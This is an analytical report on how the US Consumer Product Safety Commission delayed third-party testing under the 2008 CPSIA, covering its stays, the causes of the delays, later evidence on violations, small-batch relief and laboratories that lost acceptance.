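So testing under the toy standard could not have started before May 2011. The evidence for phthalates is weaker. The CPSC had published no notice for them by late December 2009, and Adler did not mention them in February 2011 when he listed rules for which companies already had to test. But his list was incomplete, since it also left out bicycle helmets and bunk beds.

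Although no notice existed, the CPSC's stay of testing under the toy standard still affected general certificates, which companies base on their own tests. Without the stay, the agency could have asked toy companies for these certificates while they waited for the laboratory requirements. Adler regretted that the CPSC had not done so. He noted that many retailers already demanded similar documents from their suppliers, and that a company whose toys met the standard would have had little trouble writing a certificate.

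After December 2009, children's mattresses and all-terrain vehicles (ATVs) were no longer under the CPSC's stay, but the agency had not published a notice for either. The testing requirement could not start without one, so no company had to use a laboratory for these products.

The toy standard covers loose magnets, one of the design defects behind the 2007 recalls. Adler wrote that the standard "lies at the very core of why Congress enacted the CPSIA". Yet in early 2011, three and a half years after the recalls, no law required accredited laboratories to check the magnets on a toy train, although they were checking its paint.

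### The safety limits during the stay

The stay applied to testing and certificates, but the safety rules remained in force. Limits of 600 parts per million for lead content and 1,000 parts per million for certain phthalates took effect on February 10, 2009, the same day as the first stay, as did the toy standard. The lead limit fell to 300 parts per million that August, while the stay on testing for it continued. The Act set a further cut, to 100 parts per million, for August 2011, unless the CPSC found that level technologically infeasible.

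For a wooden train made in March 2009, this meant a laboratory had to test the paint and check for small parts. The metal axles could not contain more than 600 parts per million of lead, and the magnets had to meet the toy standard, but the company could decide for itself how to make sure of both. If the company was wrong about either, the train was illegal despite the stay.

Unlike the testing duty, the limits also applied to old stock. When the CPSC announced the first stay, it warned thrift stores and small retailers that nothing they sold after February 10, 2009, including goods already on the shelf, could have more than 600 parts per million of lead in any accessible part. These shops did not have to test their goods, but the agency conceded that it is difficult to know whether a product meets the limit without a test, and pointed them to guidance on its website.

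In May 2009 the CPSC announced a separate stay on the lead limit itself for certain parts of youth ATVs, off-road motorcycles and snowmobiles (*Notice of Stay of Enforcement Pertaining to Youth Motorized Recreational Vehicles*, 2009). It also stayed the limit for some metal parts of children's bicycles. For those parts, the agency enforced neither the testing requirement nor the limit. For everything else, companies still had to meet the limits, but the CPSC had to find violations through its own inspections or hear of them from others, much as it had before 2008.

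### The 60-day cap and the legal basis for the stays

The Act allows a single 60-day extension, for one reason. The CPSC's stays lasted much longer and were mostly for other reasons. In its February 2009 Federal Register notice, the agency explained at length why it wanted a stay but cited no statutory power to issue one.

The cap did not apply to much of what the first stay covered. It limits how far the CPSC can extend a certification deadline, and a rule without a notice had no such deadline. The cap also does not apply to general certificates for adult products, although the Act gives the agency no express power to postpone those either. The stay conflicts with the cap where the CPSC had published a notice and the 90 days had run out.

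In several cases, the stay outlasted the 90-day period by more than the 60-day cap allows. For helmets, bunk beds, rattles and dive sticks, the period ended on December 1, 2009, and the stay lasted 71 more days, 11 over the cap. For bicycles it lasted at least 167 more days, and for lead content it lasted 703.

The stay for bicycles is the hardest to reconcile with the Act. In December 2009 the CPSC found "insufficient laboratory capacity" to test bicycles, and Congress had provided a 60-day extension for essentially that situation. The extension would have ended on January 30, 2010, but the CPSC chose a stay until May 17 instead.

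For children's ATVs, the agency first used the extension and then delayed testing beyond it. It published the notice in August 2010, and testing was to apply to vehicles made after November 26. On December 1, five days after that date, the commissioners voted for a 60-day extension, to January 25, 2011. CPSC's *Extension of the Date by Which Youth All-Terrain Vehicles Must Be Tested* (2010) gives the reason the Act requires, an insufficient number of accredited laboratories, though the agency knew of none at all.

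In January there were still none, and no laboratory had applied to the CPSC for acceptance. The staff memorandum in CPSC's *Ballot Vote Sheet* (2011), which reached the commissioners through the agency's general counsel, states that the law caps any extension at 60 days and that the commissioners had already used all of them. The staff offered two options. The commissioners could do nothing, in which case new youth ATVs might disappear from the market because no one could legally test them, or they could stay enforcement until a specified date. The staff recommended the second option, but the memorandum gives no legal argument for it.

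The commissioners took that advice. According to CPSC's second *Record of Commission Action* (2011), four voted for the stay, with changes to the draft, and Anne Northup abstained. CPSC's *Notice of Stay of Enforcement of Testing and Certification* (2011) sets out the conditions. ATV companies had to send the agency their general certificates and, on request, their test reports. They also had to report three times during 2011 on what they and the laboratories had done about accreditation. CPSC staff would also test some of the vehicles. These conditions gave the agency some evidence of safety and some idea of when laboratories would be ready. It had asked for nothing similar when it stayed testing for lead content.

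The memorandum makes sense only if an extension and a stay are different legal acts. An extension moves the date on which the duty begins, while a stay keeps the date but the agency undertakes not to punish anyone who misses it. The usual justification for such a stay is enforcement discretion. No agency can pursue every violation, and American courts generally let agencies choose their cases.

The CPSC acted in 2009 as though the duty survived the stay. State attorneys general can also enforce parts of the Act, and the agency could not order them to hold back. It wrote only that it "trusts" they would respect its judgment and focus on other provisions, such as the ban on selling recalled products. If the stay had removed the duty, the states would have had nothing to enforce, and the CPSC would not have needed to ask for their restraint.

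The CPSC's wording was inconsistent. The operative sentence of its February 2009 notice stays the "applicability" of the testing requirements to manufacturers, which sounds like suspending the law itself. In December 2009, the CPSC wrote more carefully that it would not take enforcement action against companies that lacked certificates based on third-party tests.

Enforcement discretion is a reasonable defense of a short stay when laboratories cannot yet do the work, but a weaker defense of one that excused a whole industry from testing for 703 days. Congress had foreseen that the schedule might prove too fast and had limited any extension to 60 days. If the CPSC could avoid that limit by calling the delay a stay, the limit had little purpose. But the companies most directly affected welcomed the stays and had no reason to challenge them in court.

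The CPSC still uses the extension, and in a recent case it did so as Congress wrote it. The first federal safety standard for neck floats, inflatable rings that hold a baby's head above water, took effect on June 15, 2026. A month earlier, in CPSC's *Extension of the Date by Which Neck Floats Must Be Tested* (2026), the agency determined that too few laboratories could test them. It postponed third-party testing by 60 days, to August 14, for companies that sent it a sample of the finished product. The standard itself applied on time to every neck float made after June 15, as the CPSC (2026) announced in June.

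## Why did the schedule slip?

When the CPSC announced its first stay in February 2009, it had not yet missed an accreditation deadline by more than ten days. It suspended most of the testing requirement because of problems it expected. In its Federal Register notice, the agency listed a budget frozen at the 2008 level, fourteen rules issued in six months, thousands of inquiries from companies, unproven test methods, laboratories it had not yet identified, undecided exemptions, and many very small firms.

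Most of these problems were real, but several were gone by the end of 2009, and the commissioners still kept the stay on lead content for two more years. Most of the delay up to late 2009 happened because the agency was overloaded. After that, the commissioners mainly chose to spare companies the cost of testing until there was a cheaper way to do it.

### Money and workload

The CPSC got its new duties in August 2008 but had to wait until March 2009 for money to carry them out. In *Testimony of the Honorable Nancy A. Nord*, Nord (2009) told a House committee that the agency had asked for an extra $29.0 million as soon as the Act passed. Congress approved $25.4 million seven months after that request. Until then, the agency ran on its 2008 budget. It also had to carry out two other new safety laws, on swimming pools and gasoline cans. The pool law alone put about 300,000 public pools under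 its authority.

According to GAO's *Consumer Safety* (2009), the CPSC had 396 full-time employees in fiscal year 2008. It had to conduct more than 40 rulemakings under the CPSIA, and start or finish about 20 of them by August 2010. Meanwhile, companies were writing and calling to ask which tests applied to them, who had to issue the certificate, and whether they could test parts instead of finished products, and staff could not answer many of these inquiries.

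The agency tried to protect work with legal deadlines. Nord told the committee that the agency had put off rules on portable generators and standards work on fire and electrical hazards. In October 2009 the CPSC told Congress that it had also postponed a list of obvious product defects because the Act set no deadline for it. The list would have made it easier to stop dangerous imports.

However, the CPSC kept closest to its schedule in the months when it had the least money. It published all four of the early notices between September and December 2008, on the old budget, then missed the March and June 2009 deadlines just as the new money was arriving. Congress could still be partly to blame, because an agency cannot hire and train chemists in a few weeks. People hired in the fall of 2008 could have been drafting notices by the spring, and the staff warned that the late funding would keep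 causing delays until the agency had absorbed it. But late funding is a poor explanation for the missing notice on the toy standard in February 2011, almost two years after the budget increased.

Nord also told the committee that the CPSC had met every deadline in its first six months, which ended in February 2009. That was nearly true, as each notice was only a few days late. But in March, two months before she testified, the agency missed the deadline for baby walkers, bouncers and jumpers.

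### Old rules and new limits

A notice of requirements has to name the tests that a laboratory must be accredited for, so the CPSC couldn't publish a notice until it had a working test. Federal rules already covered cribs, pacifiers, small parts and lead in paint, and laboratories knew how to test for compliance with them, but the limits on lead content and phthalates were new.

By February 2009 the agency's scientists had verified a method for testing lead in metal but were still validating one for plastics. They had identified a method for phthalates, but the laboratories that would have to use it had not had a proper chance to comment. An x-ray device can screen a toy for lead quickly and without damage, but there was no similar screen for phthalates. Laboratories had to destroy the sample and analyze it chemically, a method that Nord described as expensive for a small business or a crafter.

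The toy standard required many kinds of tests. Laboratories had to test surface coatings for antimony, arsenic and cadmium, measure how loud toys were and how hot battery-operated ones became, and check that cords broke away under strain. ASTM International was also about to replace the edition of the standard that Congress had just made mandatory.

The CPSC's rules for baby walkers, bouncers and jumpers were out of date, and manufacturers followed newer voluntary standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)* (2009) suggests that this was why the notice for these products never appeared. To meet the deadline, the agency would have had to accredit laboratories to test against requirements that manufacturers weren't using.

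The length of the delays fits this explanation fairly well. Testing of bicycle helmets and bunk beds, which had established rules, started about five months late, while testing for lead content and the toy standard slipped by years. But technical reasons don't explain the delay in lead content testing after October 2009, when the CPSC published its notice. The explanation is even weaker for phthalates, because the agency had a method before February 2009 but the commissioners did not approve a notice until July 2011, judging by the date of Nord's statement on the vote in the CPSC archive.

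### Exemptions and very small firms

In January 2009 the CPSC proposed four rules on which products could be exempt from the lead limit or from testing for lead. They covered materials that never contain much lead, certain electronic devices, parts that a child cannot reach, and the procedure for requesting other exclusions. Until the CPSC finished the rules, companies risked paying for tests they would turn out not to need. Book publishers were a prominent example. According to Mulock, who reviewed the Act's first months for Congress, the American Library Association complained in December 2008 that the CPSC's general counsel wanted lead tests for all books meant for children under 12.

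*Changing Positions*, a chronology published by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and five allies, blames the CPSC for the delay. The agency could exclude materials from the lead limit as soon as the Act passed, but it began using that power less than a month before the limit took effect. The criticism is fair for wood, cotton and paper. For other products the obstacle was the Act, which allowed an exclusion only if the product would not cause a child to absorb "any lead". By May 2009 the agency had found no product that met this test.

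The February notice also emphasizes how small most of the companies were. About 98 percent of American makers of toys, dolls and games had fewer than 500 employees, 81 percent had fewer than 20, and more than half had fewer than five. In a survey of craftspeople conducted in 2000, 64 percent worked alone. Many of these people had never dealt with the CPSC and did not know that its rules could apply to them.

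The CPSC worried that small manufacturers would pay for testing twice. Large manufacturers could do the testing for a general certificate in their own laboratories, but small ones had to hire an outside laboratory. If the CPSC later declined to accept that laboratory, they would have to pay another one to repeat the tests. Testing for general certificates was the pressing problem in February 2009, because accredited testing for lead content was not due to begin until September.

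It was a good reason to wait for the notice, but a weak reason to wait after October 2009, when the notice was out and companies could look up accepted laboratories. From then on, the remaining difficulty for small firms was their size. The Act has no exemption based on company size, and a workshop with three employees in 2009 would probably still have about three in 2011, so waiting would help it only if testing became cheaper.

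### The testing rule came last

The Act required companies to start testing before the CPSC had to explain how testing should work in the long run. The last notices were due in month 10, so testing under them had to start by September 12, 2009, but the testing rule was not due until month 15, in November. Even if the agency had met every deadline, companies would have spent two months testing without the rule.

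If the importer of the red wooden trains sends samples to a laboratory and they pass, it can certify the trains. But as it orders more trains and the factory buys more paint, the importer needs to know how often to test again, how many trains to send, and whether it may choose them or must take them at random. Congress left those questions to the testing rule, so a company that set up a testing program in September might have had to change it in November.

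The CPSC then made the gap much longer by not publishing a proposed rule until May 2010, six months after the final rule was due.

But the order of the deadlines cannot explain why some stages slipped and others stayed on schedule, because the stages that stayed on schedule had the widest gaps. Testing for lead in paint was due in December 2008, eleven months before the testing rule was due, and testing of children's metal jewelry was due eight months before the rule. Companies began both with a first test and a certificate, and the CPSC did not suggest that they needed to know about repeat testing first.

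### Suppliers who waited

The stronger argument for delay concerned a second rule, on component part testing, for which Congress had set no deadline. Component part testing lets a company certify a finished product based on tests of its parts or materials, often done by the supplier.

The savings could be large. Suppose a workshop makes 20 kinds of wooden animal and uses the same four paints on each. It needs 80 paint tests if it has to test every paint on every finished animal, four if it can test the paints themselves instead, and none if it can rely on tests the paint manufacturer has already done. The manufacturer can also spread the cost of testing over many more sales than the workshop can.

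Agency staff had recommended a component testing program to Congress in March 2009, and on December 16 the CPSC issued an interim policy that let companies rely on their suppliers' tests for lead. The commissioners then extended the lead content stay until February 2011, saying they wanted a market in tested components such as buttons, zippers and fabrics to develop before the stay ended.

Component testing by suppliers did not develop in time. The fullest account is the statement Commissioner Anne Northup attached to the CPSC record of the 2011 vote. At a briefing in early December 2009, a staff member told the commissioners that makers of clothing components saw the value of testing but did not want to begin until they knew how much the rule would require. Small manufacturers reported the same of their suppliers. More than a year later, Northup wrote, suppliers were still refusing to test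 or provide certificates, and the shops where many small manufacturers bought their materials had no certificates to offer.

This evidence is secondhand, since manufacturers were reporting what their suppliers had told them. It is still believable, because a button maker that paid for tests under a proposed rule might have had to pay again if the final rule differed. Northup overstated the problem when she wrote that component testing still could not support a certificate. The interim policy allowed it, but manufacturers lacked suppliers willing to do the testing.

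The stay probably made suppliers less willing to test their components. A supplier gains by testing its buttons only if its customers need certificates, and the CPSC did not require certificates during the stay. So the workshops were waiting for the suppliers, while the suppliers and the CPSC were waiting for each other. The CPSC could have ended this by finishing the component rule or by setting a date and keeping to it, but for most of 2010 it had done neither.

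### Nord, Moore and the case against the agency's leadership

Acting Chairman Nancy Nord blamed the Act's timelines. On January 30, 2009, the day of the vote on the first stay, she wrote to Congress that they were "proving to be unrealistic". She warned that the agency risked issuing rules it had not thought through if it kept up the pace.

Representative John Dingell, who had helped write the 1972 law that created the CPSC, largely agreed. *CPSIA* (Rick, 2009), a post on a toy company's blog, reproduces the letter he sent both commissioners on March 4. Dingell criticized the "unrealistic deadlines" and the lack of discretion Congress had left the agency, and thought that shortages of money and staff made both worse. He also asked ten questions, including which deadlines the agency could meet and how Congress should change the others.

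Nord and the career staff replied on March 20 in a 21-page letter. They called the deadlines impracticable and asked for the power to move effective dates and set priorities based on risk. They also wanted new limits to apply only to goods made after the limits took effect. Nord later stressed that these were the staff's recommendations.

Thomas Moore, the other commissioner, did not sign. He sent Dingell his own letter the same day (CPSC, 2009), explaining that he and Nord had not answered jointly because they viewed the Act differently and did not always agree on what it meant. As a result, the staff were sometimes unsure how to proceed, which had delayed guidance to companies. Moore thought the agency needed a third commissioner, who would also be chairman, more than it needed a new law. He conceded Nord's point that more time would have been preferable for some provisions, such as the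 toy standard.

Nord and Moore did sometimes deadlock. In May 2009 the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a trade group, asked the CPSC to postpone a separate duty to put tracking labels on children's products. Supply Chain Digest's *Consumer Products Safety Commission Denies NAM Petition to Delay Child Safety Labeling* (2009) reported that Nord voted for the delay and Moore against it, so the petition failed and the deadline stayed in place. But the two agreed on the votes that shaped the testing schedule, which were on the first notice and the first stay. Their quarrel is therefore a poor explanation for the stay, though it is a good one for the unanswered letters and late guidance.

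Leading Democrats in Congress blamed Nord herself. On February 3, 2009, the four chairmen of the committees and subcommittees that oversaw the CPSC asked President Barack Obama to replace her, writing that she had "grossly mishandled" the Act. Senator Dick Durbin, who oversaw the agency's budget, complained in March that the new money was going to an acting chairman who disdained the law.

Consumer groups made the same case. In January Kids in Danger (2009) and its allies urged Nord to issue guidance and correct misinformation spreading among small businesses. By April Public Citizen (2009) and the other groups were calling for new leadership at the agency and opposing any changes to the Act. They also accused industry of changing its story. In August 2008 the Toy Industry Association had applauded the Act and announced that manufacturers and large retailers were already moving to comply.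 In December the National Association of Manufacturers complained that the CPSC had given companies too little guidance. By March its president, John Engler, was saying that the deadlines had made it impossible for industry or the agency to prepare (*NAM Says Consumer Product Safety Law Actually Hindering Safety*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2009).

The complaints grew, and Public Citizen's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act* lists them month by month with a reply to each. Their growth does not prove bad faith, because a company can welcome a law in August and find out in December that nobody can tell it how to comply. The groups also criticized Nord for having once said that the CPSC needed no more resources, but she and Moore asked for $29.0 million as soon as the Act passed. Both had approved of the final Act, according to a 2008 U.S. Congress briefing.

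Obama did change the leadership, choosing Inez Tenenbaum as chairman and Robert Adler as a commissioner. *Increasing Numbers*, a client note from the law firm Kelley Drye, predicted that the change could reduce the "perceived gridlock". The notices for helmets, bunk beds and bicycles appeared in September 2009, and the one for lead content in October. Better leadership may have helped, but the new money had come at about the same time, and it is hard to separate their effects.

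The leadership argument doesn't explain the delays after that. By December 2009 the CPSC had a new chairman, five commissioners and a larger budget, roughly what Moore and the consumer groups had wanted. The commissioners still extended the stay on lead content twice, and Moore voted with the majority both times.

### Northup against Adler

Northup believed that the CPSC should not enforce testing for lead content until a year after both the testing rule and the component part rule were final. She argued that companies need a long time to get from design to production and would otherwise have to change their procedures twice. Her colleagues had once agreed with her. At the meeting on December 16, 2009, Tenenbaum had said that she would never lift the stay before the testing rule was in place, and Adler had also said that the testing rule should come first. Nord had wanted proof that component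 testing worked in the market.

Commissioner Robert Adler had changed his mind by the next day. In his dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Robert Adler Regarding the Stay of Enforcement* (2009), he argued that Congress had tied the start of testing only to the accreditation of laboratories. The testing rule was about repeat tests, while the stay covered only the first test for a certificate. He also warned that if the commissioners waited for the rule, they might extend the stay "repeatedly and endlessly".

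His best evidence was what the CPSC had already done. Companies had been testing lead paint, cribs and small parts for months without a testing rule. On the day the commissioners debated whether lead content testing could start without one, they voted unanimously to start the testing of helmets, bunk beds, rattles and dive sticks, and no one objected that the rule was missing. By 2011 he could also quote the agency's staff, who had advised that it was "not necessary for the testing rule to be complete" before the initial lead tests began.

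Adler added that most manufacturers already tested their products and that most large retailers had demanded lead tests from suppliers for months. Industry representatives had told GAO much the same, and some retailers had set stricter lead limits than the Act's. A stay was therefore unfair to companies that had spent money to be ready on time.

This settles the argument about the testing rule in Adler's favor, but it only partly answers Northup's point about component parts. To test a bunk bed or a helmet, a laboratory mostly needs the finished product, so a supplier's certificate would save little. Lead content is different, because a jacket's zipper, snaps, thread and printed label may each need a separate test. The retailers' demands show that companies selling to big chains could comply, but they are little evidence that someone who sews children's clothes at home and sells them at a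 craft fair could.

In his 2011 dissent, Adler wrote that companies were protesting because they feared the cost of outside testing, and that the missing rules were not "the real reason." He expected them to fear that cost just as much once the rules were final. He sympathized with the small firms but thought only Congress could help them.

Northup's own statement supports him on this. She wrote that many small manufacturers might never be able to bear the cost of third-party testing. She accepted the February 2011 date partly because it gave Congress another year to "fix" the Act. She would not have needed that year if she had been waiting only for the rules. *CPSIA* (2010), a toy company's letter to the agency, opposed the proposed testing rule in August 2010 under the heading "The End of (Business) Life As We Know It". Companies wanted the CPSC to finish the rule before testing began,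 but at least some of them did not want the rule either.

In August 2009, GAO attributed the delays to the number of rules, the lack of money, and the CPSC's need to balance consumer protection against the interests of industry. It recommended that the agency carry out the Act's main provisions quickly, including the stayed testing requirements. The CPSC told Congress in October that it fully agreed, but in December it postponed the lead content testing requirement for another year.

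### Were there too few laboratories?

Congress had allowed 60 extra days in case of a shortage of laboratories, but the CPSC reported such a shortage only for bicycles and children's ATVs.

There is no sign of a shortage of laboratories to test for lead content. Some could already do the tests in December 2009, and Adler expected more by August 2010. Northup argued at length in 2011 for a longer stay but never claimed that laboratories were scarce.

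The problem with laboratories described in the February 2009 notice was that the CPSC had not yet identified which ones were accredited for the new tests. It could not do so until it had published the requirements, so the delay was at the agency, and more laboratories would not have shortened it. The same is true of the toy standard and phthalates. Until the CPSC published requirements for those tests, no laboratory could apply to it for acceptance, so no one could know whether there would be enough laboratories.

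The 60-day extension therefore helped little. It did not apply to the causes that delayed most products, and it was too short for the two products it did apply to.

### Why the first four stages held

The table compares the stages by what the CPSC had to work with and what got in the way.

| Stage | Safety rule and test method | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in paint, cribs, pacifiers, small parts | Existing rules with known tests | None that lasted more than days |
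| Children's metal jewelry | New lead limit; test procedure ready in December 2008 | None that lasted more than days |
| Baby walkers | Existing rule, out of date | Apparently, the need for a new standard |
| Helmets, bunk beds, rattles, dive sticks | Existing rules | Workload |
| Bicycles | Existing rule | Workload, then too few laboratories |
| Children's ATVs | Newly mandatory standard | No laboratories |
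| Lead content | New limit; methods ready by October 2009 | Test methods, then cost and component testing |
| Phthalates | New limit; method identified by February 2009 | No quick screen; notice approved only in July 2011 |
| Toy standard | Voluntary standard made mandatory | Many kinds of test; no notice by February 2011 |

Congress scheduled the easier work first. For most of the early stages, the CPSC could take an existing rule, name the existing test and require the usual accreditation. It also handled a new limit for metal jewelry on time, because the task involved only one metal, one kind of product and one laboratory procedure. The lead content requirement covered nearly everything made for children, including clothes and books, so it affected thousands of companies that had never had to test anything for the CPSC.

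The early stages also came before the opposition had organized. Mulock found that, judging by press coverage, the Act seemed to be going fairly smoothly through the fall of 2008, but stories about confusion and expense multiplied as February 10, 2009 approached. By then the CPSC had published all four early notices. On April 1 clothing makers, ATV dealers, librarians and crafters rallied on Capitol Hill for changes to the Act, and members of Congress had already introduced at least ten bills to soften it. The next day the Senate voted 58 to 39 against one attempt to help small and home businesses.

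The first stay then made enforcement of some testing requirements depend on a further decision by the commissioners. The duty to test for lead in paint took effect 90 days after the notice without one. The 90 days also ran out for lead content, but the commissioners still had to decide whether to enforce that requirement. In the February 2009 notice, they had promised a vote on ending the stay, so every company that feared the cost of testing knew when to campaign for an extension. The majority twice found it easier to extend the stay than to end it.

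In January 2011 the commissioners reversed course and decided that the stay on lead content would end automatically. Tenenbaum no longer insisted that the testing rule be in place first, but Adler still expected the same outcry for more time in December.

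## Did mandatory testing make products safer, and what did it cost?

Mandatory testing probably made children's products safer, but nobody has measured by how much. The CPSC finds fewer children's products with illegal levels of lead and other toxic substances than it did in 2014, but it cannot say why, and the available figures begin after the stricter limits took effect. The costs are also poorly documented. The clearest sign that they were a burden is that Congress excused small manufacturers from many of the tests in August 2011, more than four months before the stay on lead-content testing was due to end.

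### Fewer violations, for unclear reasons

According to GAO's January 2026 report, violations of the rules on lead, phthalates and the heavy metals in the toy standard fell overall and in most years from fiscal year 2014 to 2024. Lead was the most common problem, and the CPSC identified 6,238 samples that broke its lead rules, or about 570 a year. More than 90 percent of the samples the agency collected came from imported products.

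Fewer violations may not mean fewer dangerous toys, because CPSC investigators pick shipments that look risky instead of sampling at random. The number of violations they find therefore depends on how many investigators there are and where they look. Agency officials told GAO they could not definitively explain the trend. Companies might be complying better, but staffing had also changed, and smaller shipments may not contain enough units to sample and test. In 2020 the pandemic forced investigators to examine shipments remotely, without their handheld screening devices. GAO judged the data reliable for describing which toxic substances the CPSC had found, a narrower use than measuring safety.

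The CPSC also examines only a small share of imported children's products. About 140 million shipments of these products entered the country in fiscal year 2024, most of them small parcels. The agency had staff at 23 of 328 ports in August 2025, and in 2024 it carried out about 65,900 import examinations of all kinds. Even if all of them had involved children's products, that would be about one examination for every 2,100 shipments.

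Recalls are harder still to interpret. CPSC (2026) announced 542 recalls and safety warnings for the previous year, 32 percent more than the year before and the most in its history. The agency counts this as a success, whereas in 2007 Congress took a wave of recalls as proof that the system had failed. Both views make some sense, because a recall means that a dangerous product went on sale and that someone found the danger. The total is weak evidence about toy safety because it covers all consumer products, including the recall of five million above-ground swimming pools.

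Injury records are a poor way to judge whether mandatory testing reduced harm from lead. Lead does its damage slowly, and CPSC officials told GAO that such harm is difficult to trace to a product. When a child goes to hospital after choking on a magnet, by contrast, doctors can usually name the toy.

### Stricter limits or outside tests?

The CPSIA lowered the legal limits for lead and required companies to pay a laboratory to check that their products met them. For lead content, the stay separated the two changes by almost three years, from February 2009 to the end of 2011. If someone had tested a random sample of toys every year from 2008 to 2013, they could have estimated how much the laboratory checks added to the effect of the lower limits. The estimate would have been rough, because large retailers were already demanding lead tests during the stay. GAO's figures start in October 2013,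 too late for this comparison.

Changing the limits also changed what counts as a violation. A plastic toy with 200 parts per million of lead was legal in 2010, but the same toy made in 2012 was not, so violations could have risen while toys were getting safer. The lead limits have not changed since 2011, so GAO's figures don't have this problem. For the same reason, a new limit cannot explain the decline between 2014 and 2024. The start of lead testing cannot explain it either, unless companies took years to adjust.

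The case for mandatory testing is stronger for paint than for metal and plastic. The painted toys recalled in 2007 broke an existing limit, so laboratory tests would have caught many of them. Most metal and plastic parts had no legal limit to be tested against before 2009. Testing those parts can only have improved compliance with the new limit, which is what made any of them illegal.

The most direct evidence is a CPSC study of certificates from 2018, which GAO summarizes. Shipments without a certificate were five times as likely to violate the agency's rules on lead, phthalates, heavy metals and some other hazards. A missing certificate is therefore a good reason to inspect a shipment. But the finding does not prove that testing made the other shipments safer, since a careful importer may buy better paint and also keep its paperwork in order.

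If testing works as Congress intended, most of its benefit never appears in the CPSC's records. When the red paint on a wooden train fails a laboratory test, for example, the importer changes the paint or cancels the order, and the CPSC never sees the train. The number of products that fail testing would therefore be the most informative figure about the regime, but GAO's report does not include it.

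### What GAO examined

GAO worked on the report from July 2024 to January 2026 at the request of Senators Patty Murray and Jon Ossoff. Its staff interviewed CPSC investigators at six ports and watched them work at four. They also reviewed the agency's rules and procedures, studied 34 laboratory applications, and interviewed four laboratories, an industry group and three consumer groups. GAO cautions that neither the ports nor the laboratories were a representative sample. It did not retest any toys, so the report is good evidence of how the CPSC supervises laboratories but not of how often the laboratories' test results are correct.

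Investigators at the ports screen products with handheld devices for lead, other heavy metals and phthalates. No phthalate screen existed in 2009. They also ask for the certificate and the test report. If the product fails the screening or the papers are missing, investigators may send a sample to the CPSC's own laboratory.

A shipment that lacks a certificate can still enter the country, although the CPSC told Congress in 2009 that staff could simply refuse it. Importers are supposed to produce the certificate within 24 hours of an examination, but some do not, and customs officers may have to release the goods in the meantime because the port is short of storage space. Electronic filing, compulsory since July 2026, should help, because the CPSC now gets seven pieces of information from the certificate when the goods arrive, including the date and place of testing. The agency had worked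 on the system for more than ten years. When GAO asked how the agency would make sure importers filed on time and accurately, officials said they were still working on a plan but could not produce any documents about it.

GAO's main criticism of laboratory oversight was that the CPSC checked past violations only for manufacturer-owned laboratories. The criticism is stronger because the CPSC already had reason to look further: its 2018 study had found that products tested at certain laboratories had higher violation rates than products tested at others.

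The CPSC had also failed to review its lead limits. Even good laboratories can test only against the existing limits, and the Act requires the CPSC to review these at least every five years and lower them if that is technologically feasible. By January 2026 it should have reviewed the paint limit three times and the content limit twice, but it had done no reviews, which officials blamed on limited resources.

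GAO made four recommendations:

- Write a plan to check that importers file accurate certificate data on time.
- Use violation records to assess the risks of independent and government laboratories.
- Review the lead limits and the method for measuring lead in paint, and set down a process for doing so every five years.
- Set down how staff should keep up with the science on phthalates and other toxic substances.

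The CPSC agreed to all four.

### The cost to small makers and the relief of August 2011

Neither GAO's report nor the CPSC's guide for small manufacturers gives the price of a typical test. But a laboratory charges the same for a test however many toys the customer sells, which explains why small makers objected. If the tests for one toy design cost a hypothetical $500, they would add half a cent to the cost of each toy in a run of 100,000 and $10 to each toy in a run of 50.

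Both Northup and Adler had looked to Congress for help, and Congress dealt with this in Public Law 112-28, enacted on August 12, 2011. The law required the CPSC to find cheaper alternatives to laboratory testing for "small batch manufacturers", and to exempt those manufacturers if it decided that no practicable alternative existed. Until it had done one or the other, it could not require a registered small manufacturer to use an accredited laboratory for the tests that qualified for relief. Small makers, who had relied on the agency's promise not to enforce the testing duty, now had a legal right to this relief.

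To qualify as a small batch manufacturer, a company must stay within two limits for the previous year. The first is on total revenue from consumer products, which the law set at $1 million, adjusted for inflation. It is now $1,480,296, according to CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturer's Registry Information*. The second is 7,500 units of the product in question. Sales of adult products and sales by any company under common control count toward the revenue limit, so a large firm can't qualify by splitting itself into small ones.

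The company must also register every year. It still has to meet every safety limit and issue a children's product certificate, but it can base parts of the certificate on evidence other than tests by a CPSC-accepted laboratory. CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party Testing* lists the company's own tests, tests by a laboratory that the CPSC has not accepted, and a supplier's written assurance. A manufacturer that has none of these must pay for testing by an accredited laboratory. These terms are less generous than the exemption in the statute, but that exemption depends on a finding by the CPSC.

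The law allows no relief for durable infant or toddler products, or for the first five stages of the 2008 timetable, which cover lead in paint; cribs and pacifiers; small parts; children's metal jewelry; and baby bouncers, walkers and jumpers. Relief is available for the last and largest stage, "all other" rules. For example, a small workshop that paints wooden animals must still send its paint to an accredited laboratory, but it can rely on a supplier's assurance about the lead in a metal hinge. It can also vouch for its own magnets, because the toy standard was in the last stage too. The CPSC can withdraw relief for a particular rule if it finds, after a hearing, that full testing is reasonably necessary for health or safety.

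The relief does little for most importers because CPSC requires both the importer and the foreign factory to meet the limits. The importer of the red trains might sell only 500 a year, but if the factory in China makes 50,000, the importer must pay for every test.

Other exclusions apply to companies of any size. Ordinary books and paper goods such as magazines, posters and greeting cards no longer need third-party testing, an exemption that came almost three years after librarians complained about the requirement. Books still need testing if they are for children aged three or younger, have "inherent play value", or have plastic or metal parts beyond the binding. The metal parts of bicycles no longer need third-party tests for lead.

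Congress also made the CPSC ask the public how to cut testing costs for everyone else. The U.S. Code lists the ideas the agency had to raise, such as letting two importers of the same product share one test, letting a laboratory test only some of a product's many components, or accepting proof that a toy meets another country's standard. The agency then had a year to change its rules, but the law did not require it to change anything. The CPSC has decided that some materials, such as untreated wood and natural textiles, do not need lead tests.

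### Laboratories that lost CPSC acceptance

The CPSC investigated 21 laboratories from 2014 through August 2025, returning 17 to active status and withdrawing its acceptance of two. It withdrew its acceptance of four more on a single day in January 2026, and of another in April. All seven laboratories that lost acceptance are in China.

| Laboratory | Withdrawn | What it did, according to the CPSC | How the problem came to light |
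|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area Compliance Laboratories (Dongguan) | Dec. 2023 | Used another laboratory's address and emblem on about 690 reports over some 10 years | Not stated |
| Shenzhen LCS | Dec. 2023 | Issued false test reports | The evidence included a Chinese government penalty from June 2021 |
| Shenzhen GTT | Jan. 2026 | Falsified reports and moved its premises without disclosing it | "Investigators", not further identified |
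| Dongguan True Safety | Jan. 2026 | Broke testing rules and hid the suspension of its accreditation | Not stated, but its accreditation had been suspended |
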